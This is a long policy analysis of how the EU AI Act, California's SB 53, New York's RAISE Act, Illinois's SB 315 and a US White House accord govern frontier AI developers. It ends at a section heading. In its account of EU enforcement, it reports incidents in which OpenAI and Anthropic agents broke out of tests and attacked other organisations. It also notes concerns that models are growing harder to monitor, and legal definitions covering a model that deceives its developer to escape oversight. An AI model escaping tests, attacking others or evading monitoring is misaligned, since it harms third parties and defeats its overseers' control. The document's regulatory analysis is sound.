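The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places binding duties, most of them stated as principles, on AI developers and gives officials increasingly forceful powers to enforce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, holds these powers for general-purpose models, and its AI Office does the daily work. Before the Commission demands information, access to a model or corrective measures, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue, a formal exchange with the developer concerned.

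The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The enforcement record therefore covers about four months, up to early December 2026.

### Duties under Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to providers, the companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, on the EU market. A provider must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training material. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), some open-source models are exempt from parts of the documentation duty, unless they carry systemic risk.

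Systemic risk is, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes it in models above its threshold of training computation. Article 55 gives providers of these models four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
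- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and theft

The European Commission says the rules for models also apply to AI agents, although the Act doesn't treat agents as a separate category. None of the four duties specifies which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

### How the code of practice fills in the duties

Much of the missing detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and companies that decline must still comply with Article 55. Following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance, but it isn't conclusive proof.

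A company that signs must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, tests for them, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It explains that decision in a Model Report, which resembles a safety case. The report must state the conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold and include all relevant test results. For each evaluation, it must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can see more than the scores. The company updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

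A company must submit its Model Report to the AI Office by the day it releases the model, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. Officials may therefore start reading about the model after the public has started using it. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter one first.

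The commitment on incidents comes closest to a rule because it sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model helped to cause, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
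| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An official can check most of this by comparing two dates. Deciding what counts as "serious" still takes some judgement, and the code allows for "exceptional circumstances". A bigger weakness is that the reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly may report late without missing a deadline.

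The commitment on acceptable risk leaves far more to the developer. For the main risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, add a safety margin for errors and later improvements, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. The code doesn't specify where any tier should begin or how large the margin should be.

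Anthropic signed the code and later dropped its own promise to pause. The code has no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind, so Anthropic still has to hold back a model if it judges the risks unacceptable. But Anthropic also sets the criteria for "unacceptable" and can revise them. It must record what changed and why, so the AI Office can ask questions if Anthropic changes a risk tier just as a model approaches it.

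### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek were not on the list. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*.

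Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed the code, but it must show by its own means that it meets them. The European Commission expects non-signatories to report how they intend to comply. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, according to *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a summary of the official guidelines by the law firm Paul, Weiss. For companies that follow the code, the Commission's *General FAQ* says enforcement will focus on whether they keep to it. The Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

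The European Commission promised that, for the first year only, it would assume good faith if a signatory had not yet carried out every commitment, and would help it comply instead of treating it as having broken the Act. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. This lets them influence the meaning of words such as "appropriate", which Meta, as a non-signatory, can't do through the taskforce.

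### The Commission's powers, in order

| Article | What the Commission can do | Where dialogue fits |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information | The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue before the request |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it, and require access | It may hold one before demanding access |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It may hold one first, and the Commission can make the developer's offers binding |
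| 101 | Impose a fine | There is no dialogue stage, but the developer can answer the preliminary findings |

Dialogue is optional at every stage. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. The Commission can also send a request when its scientific panel of independent experts gives good reasons for it.

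If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself under Article 92. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details. Officials can ask for source code, model weights, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what they tested, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare for the next test. On paper, these powers go well beyond using a model through its public interface.

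Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It therefore needs skilled evaluators before it can use this power. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists no such condition for ordering compliance with the Act or restricting a model.

If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by offering to change their behaviour. The developer can propose a remedy that officials might not have thought of, and will find it hard to claim later that the remedy is impossible. But a settlement may leave open whether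 the developer broke the law, so other developers learn less from it.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. The procedural rules give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each request for information or invitation to a dialogue restarts that period, up to a total of ten years (longer if a court case is pending), so a developer can't escape a fine just by prolonging the talks. In an emergency, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings, if it finds on first examination that the developer has broken the Act.

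### A dispute over a cyberattack test

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion writes in its framework that cyber risk is acceptable as long as its model solves fewer than 30 of 100 attack tasks. Its Model Report gives a score of 22. A month after release, a university group gives the model better tools and reports a score of 41. The developer replies that no real attacker would have those tools.

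1. The AI Office invites the developer to a structured dialogue. The developer explains how it tested the model but won't hand over full transcripts.
2. The Commission requests the transcripts under Article 91, along with a list of the tools that the developer's staff tried. A refusal or a misleading answer could itself lead to a fine. The developer complies, and the documents show that its staff stopped after two days with basic tools.
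3. Nobody can tell from these documents what the model can really do, so the Commission demands access under Article 92, including to a version without safeguards. Its experts get a score of 38 with tools that are easy to buy.
4. In a second dialogue, under Article 93, the developer offers to limit the model's cyber functions to vetted customers and to repeat its tests with better tools within 30 days. The Commission makes both promises binding. If it had found them too weak, it could have ordered stronger measures or restricted the model.
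5. Four months later, the developer gives everyone access again. The Commission opens proceedings for a fine, or reopens them if it had closed them earlier. It sends its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The fine could be as much as €600 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* page adds that the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

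The outcome of this case depends largely on the limit the developer set for itself. Once the experts get a score of 38, the developer can hardly argue that the risk is acceptable, because it set its own limit at 30. If it had set the limit at 60, the AI Office would first have had to show that 60 was too high, without an agreed standard to point to. A cautious developer therefore gives officials more to use against it than a careless one does, which encourages developers to set high limits unless officials also examine the limits. The Act also doesn't say how long the Commission may spend on any of the first four steps, and the model could stay on sale throughout unless the Commission ordered interim measures.

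### What the Commission did from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes as a lawyer who represents model providers, and says that until then officials had been very cooperative. The letters bore the title "Simple request for information", which sounds optional. However, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the requests as legally binding. A company may ignore a "simple" request under separate rules for AI systems, but those rules don't govern requests to model providers under Article 91. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on the 26th.)

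One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq says this second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* gives more than 30 as the total for both sets.

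Informal dialogue apparently spared some companies a formal request. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said not every provider received a request because officials had already been in close dialogue with some. This saves work on both sides and rewards companies that come forward. But the Commission didn't publish a list of recipients, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had avoided a request because it had given good answers or just because it had attended meetings.

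On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about incidents in which their agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

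ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Virkkunen explained the questions to journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A strict deadline would not have solved that problem, because it runs from the moment a company finds out.

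According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the replies arrived on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had therefore used the first power in the table on both companies but had not announced using any of the others.

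Any proceedings will probably raise the question of whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts some research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. That reading is reasonable, because Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and signatories of the code have agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life. If the companies won on this point, the Act would be weakest in the months before release, when outsiders know least about a model.

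### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Divided among five frontier developers, that would be eight people each, whereas the New York Fed had 21 for each of its largest firms in 2014. The real number is lower because those 40 people also deal with smaller companies.

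The AI Office's work has also grown. In July 2026 the EU made the Commission the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI inside very large platforms and search engines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the draft procedural rules that the Commission published for this work in October. Some of this work overlaps with supervising models, but much of it probably concerns ordinary products that pose no systemic risk.

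Outside help makes up for part of the shortage. The scientific panel has 60 experts, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing. The Commission can also hire independent experts, but it has to consider whether they had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. This rule is a sensible precaution against capture, though it may exclude some of the people who know the models best. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models.

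Officials had little direct access to such models before August. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not yet produced access. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. In July, Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, still described the Commission as relying on negotiated access. The Commission can now demand access and may fine a developer that refuses. It is unclear whether its staff could then find something that the developer's own testers had missed, and there is no public example yet.

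### Objections from industry

Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis. The code repeatedly uses the word "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something better. It defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best. After reading these definitions, a developer may still not know whether it has tested enough.

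The usual reply is that more precise wording would soon be wrong, and that developers can ask the AI Office what it expects. Because the answers can stay private, this reply is more convincing for companies that talk to the AI Office regularly than for those that don't. The AI Office could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the positions it takes in these talks, without naming the company or revealing its secrets.

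Other companies object to the burden. In April, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called for significant improvements to the draft procedural rules. In September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight, as Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. They said such standards could keep up with changing practice and avoid a race to cut corners.

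Defenders of the code answer that much of it describes work the leading companies already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the safety measures in the third draft with the companies' own commitments and practices. The comparison helps show whether a measure is feasible, although a company can still find it burdensome to prove to an official that it does what it voluntarily promised. The code also lets developers reuse earlier assessments and gives small companies simpler ways to comply. For OpenAI or Google, the cost of writing reports is tiny next to the cost of computing. A delayed release would be a more serious burden, but the code keeps that risk small by not making companies wait for approval.

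### The developer's own judgement

Critics on the other side think the Act trusts developers too much. Uuk's newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to be ready to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market as well as requests for information.

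Developers do face several checks. The code generally requires outside evaluators, and a company must justify any exception. Officials receive sample transcripts and can ask for more. They can also repeat the tests under Article 92, and the Act does not oblige them to accept a developer's own definition of acceptable risk. Virkkunen has already suggested a simpler standard. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, published by cash.ch, reports her saying that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That would be a poor rule by itself, because it would encourage companies to stop describing dangers.

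These checks work only if officials use them, and so far the critics have seemed right. The Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers, and by early December it had not announced an evaluation of any model. But the AI Office could examine the developers' limits without testing anything. It already receives the unredacted frameworks of every company that has signed the safety chapter, so it can compare their tiers for cyberattacks or biological weapons and ask the most lenient company to justify the difference. A few of the 40 safety staff could do this in weeks, and the comparison would show whether the companies' definitions of acceptable risk are similar enough to become a common rule.

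## US state laws that bind developers to their own published safety rules

California's SB 53 lets a developer define acceptable risk, requires it to publish that definition, and allows the state to seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow it. European officials can also challenge the definition itself. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of its design and take effect a year later.

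### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in the AGORA legal database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The revenue test exempts small companies from these duties, but it also exempts a heavily funded laboratory that has not sold anything yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of $1 billion in research spending would cover such a laboratory.

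Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

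A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include:

- the capability thresholds it uses, and how it tests for them
- the safeguards it applies when a model could be dangerous
- how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights
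- the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

California's SB 53 sets no threshold and prescribes no test. For example, it requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but doesn't require that approach to involve much outside assessment.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outsiders were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

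### How a company's own text becomes enforceable

Suppose a large developer writes in its framework, "We will not release a model that solves 30 or more of our 100 cyberattack tasks unless only vetted customers can use it", and then gives the public a model that solved 38. California's SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", even though the law contains no rule about cyberattack tasks. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation without having to prove that the model was dangerous or that 30 was the right limit.

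In Kaplow's terms, the company pays to write the rule and the state pays only to enforce it. The company can also revise the rule much faster than a legislature could.

SB 53 also prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their own frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publishes a strict framework and ignores it therefore risks violating the law if it claims to have complied.

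But the state enforces only what the company wrote. If the framework had said "We consider cyberattack results carefully when we decide on a release", the Attorney General would have almost nothing to enforce. None of the three state laws directly forbids a developer to release a dangerous model. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version of the RAISE Act leaves it out.

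### Incidents, internal use and whistleblowers

Developers report some information only to the state. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers the theft or alteration of model weights, or loss of control of a model, only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of even the world's best model's weights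 if nobody was hurt. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer that had signed the safety chapter would have five days to report the same theft.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This duty covers the period before release. However, the summary's usefulness depends on the underlying assessment, and SB 53 doesn't require a new assessment each quarter.

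Employees are a second source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

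In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) consider SB 53's whistleblower protections too limited. California already protects employees in general when they report a breach of law. But a model can pose a serious danger without anyone having broken a law, and SB 53 does not protect engineers outside the safety team who report such a danger.

### New York and Illinois

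The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the engrossed Illinois bill, which may differ in details from the Act the governor later signed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
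| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | Same wording as California |
| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours, on the same test |
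| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
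| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| First official summary of incidents due | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

In all three states, the main penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must still publish a basic report at release and report incidents, but it doesn't face these fines if it fails to.

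New York's law was stricter at first. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the version the legislature passed allowed fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. It also required developers to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law close to California's.

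### Vague frameworks and later changes

These laws give developers an incentive to write vaguely, much as the EU's approach gives them an incentive to set lenient limits. A framework that omitted one of the ten subjects would break the law, but one that mentioned all ten in general terms might not. New York's requirement to describe the subjects "in detail" should make vague frameworks easier to challenge. The regulator and the courts will decide how much detail is enough.

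Ambiguous safety rules can lead to disputes over whether a developer has followed them. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as a "High" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving at that risk level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

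Outsiders could make this accusation within days because the framework was public, which is a point in the law's favour. But only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and OpenAI could defend itself with its own interpretation of a sentence it had written. A regulator in regular contact with the company could have asked about that sentence before the release.

A developer can also change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer doesn't need approval, and the justification doesn't have to be good. If it raised its cyberattack limit from 30 tasks to 60 on 1 March and released a model the next day, it could wait until 31 March to publish the change and explain it. The statute doesn't specify whether the new limit would apply before it was published. A legislature could fix most of this problem by requiring developers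 to publish any weakening 30 days *before* relying on it.

A developer can also keep promises out of the enforceable document altogether. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. When it dropped its promise to pause from the voluntary policy two months later, the change mattered under SB 53 only to the extent that the compliance framework contained the same promise. The ban on misleading statements covers both documents, but openly dropping a promise is not misleading.

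The fines are also small. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so it could easily earn more from an early release than it would pay for breaking its framework. The total fine would depend heavily on how a court counted violations, which SB 53 doesn't define. For the largest companies, a public finding that they broke their own safety rules would probably hurt more than the fine, because customers and investors would read it.

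There will be little official evidence on compliance before 2027. California's first summary of incident reports is not due until 1 January 2027, and it will combine the reports and leave out names.

### Auditors and assessors

Illinois goes further than the other two states in checking whether companies follow their own published rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 53 that required yearly audits from 2030, which would have given the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted California law does not require audits. The Illinois audits start in 2028, which gives auditors much less time to prepare.

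Under the engrossed Illinois bill, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

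This would catch a company that promised to run a test and didn't, but it is much weaker against a vague framework. Winter and Bullock distinguish between auditing whether a company's policies are adequate and auditing whether the company follows them. Illinois requires only the second, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that faithfully followed a poor framework. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee is fixed. The auditor reads the full documents, but the state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the report.

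Two other California bills had not become law when Newsom signed SB 53. One of them, SB 813, would in its 2025 form let the Attorney General designate private bodies to set standards for AI developers and certify those that met them. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain a defence if someone sued it over harm its model had caused. The certifying body could reject a framework as inadequate, which the Illinois auditor cannot do. The new danger is that developers would look for the most lenient body and still get the legal protection.

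The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. That would make careless auditors easier to identify, but it would not by itself require any developer to hire an auditor.

### How much dialogue the laws provide for

SB 53 provides for very little dialogue-based supervision. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* directs developers to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review the incident reports and may pass them on. The statute gives it no power to question staff, demand test results or delay a release. Five large developers reporting quarterly would send the office 20 summaries a year, whereas the New York Fed's teams received some of their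 banks' documents every day.

New York has created something closer to a supervisor. Its new office sits within the state's bank and insurance regulator, which already has examiners. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. This resembles Wills's proposal to prohibit an activity unless the company submits to supervision, though the statement mostly covers owners, addresses and contacts. The contacts must be available to receive officials' inquiries, and the office can require more information in the statement. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the regulator's powers to make rules and enforce the Act as broad.

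If New York's office used its powers to require more detail and its staff called the contacts every month, the state would have a modest supervisory dialogue within a year or two. But the Act's reporting and disclosure sections don't let officials test a model or attend a meeting, and the office could fulfill its duties by merely collecting the forms. In Illinois, most of the detailed conversation would be between the company and its auditor.

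### Gathering information before imposing restrictions

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should start by gathering information. They think AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows which risks it will bring, and that governments will have to oversee it in some form. Building a competent agency takes years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will start too late. Restricting developers now could also be a mistake, because governments are bad at predicting technology. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 US law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

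They propose collecting information, hiring experts and creating flexible powers now, and restricting developers only when the need is clear. They point out that this takes little effort. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send the government an email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, although some wanted changes to the details. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

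One objection to reporting requirements is that reports achieve little if nobody who reads them can tell a good risk assessment from a bad one. Winter and Bullock largely accept this for the states, which they say generally lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential reports securely and use them. They recommend that states require public documents, which academics and advocacy groups can examine, and leave confidential reporting to the federal government. SB 53's public framework fits this advice, and the Midas Project's complaint is an example of an outside group examining such a document. The quarterly summaries on internal use don't fit it, because California exempts them from its public records law. They are therefore useful only if the state's own staff understand them.

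Thirty specialists at $300,000 each would cost $9 million a year, or $1.8 million per company if New York divided the bill equally among five developers. Hiring thirty good ones would probably be harder than paying them, especially if each state tried to do it separately.

Bullock concedes that libertarians may see the plan as giving the government powers and hoping it doesn't invent reasons to use them. It seems at least as likely that the government will act too late, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did despite having plenty of information and real powers. Winter and Bullock mention one remedy, conditional rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. None of the three state laws contains such a rule, except where a company has put one in its own framework.

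They also want an agency to define which models count as "frontier". SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have looked outdated within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind a leading system. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature still has to pass them.

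### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could pre-empt state AI laws, meaning that federal law would replace or cancel them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as National Law Review noted. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law overriding many state AI laws.

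An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but it can lead to lawsuits and put pressure on a state's budget. Illinois enacted SB 315 anyway in July 2026. In the same month, Bullock was still urging governments to avoid premature and overbroad pre-emption.

The usual argument for pre-emption, that fifty different laws would be expensive to follow and could slow American companies down, is fairly weak against these three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that they share the same definitions, thresholds and basic structure, and that a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet the ordinary deadline in each state. A better argument is that the federal government has more expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and could properly evaluate the confidential reports.

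The state laws already allow a federal standard to replace their incident-reporting rules. California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead, though New York would still require copies of the reports. The engrossed Illinois bill accepts a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits. These clauses apply only if a federal standard exists. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating one, developers' published frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States.

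## Government dialogue without binding powers in the United States and Britain

The US federal government's main agreement with frontier developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new official name for AI). Britain has relied on voluntary agreement for longer, mostly by testing models that developers choose to share. In both countries, the officials who conduct most of the dialogue cannot require developers to answer, but they have persuaded them to fix weaknesses. In June 2026, the US government's use of export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its newest model for almost three weeks.

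### What the six companies signed

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is one page long. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it commits them to four layers of control:

- internal controls that watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, both while a company trains a model and after release, and that stop the model from hacking or getting into systems it was not meant to reach
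- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the team's and the auditor's reports

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors. But financial auditors apply detailed accounting standards, and nobody has written the equivalent for AI models. The signatories say they will meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute could avoid most of that problem by having an agency set the standards.

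None of the four layers obliges a company to show its results to the government or to hold back a dangerous model. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that there is also no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

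President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments, and the companies averaged about half of the available points. A company may have kept a promise without disclosing it, so the score probably understates compliance, but outsiders could still verify little of it two years later.

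### The Super Intelligence Force and its idea of dialogue

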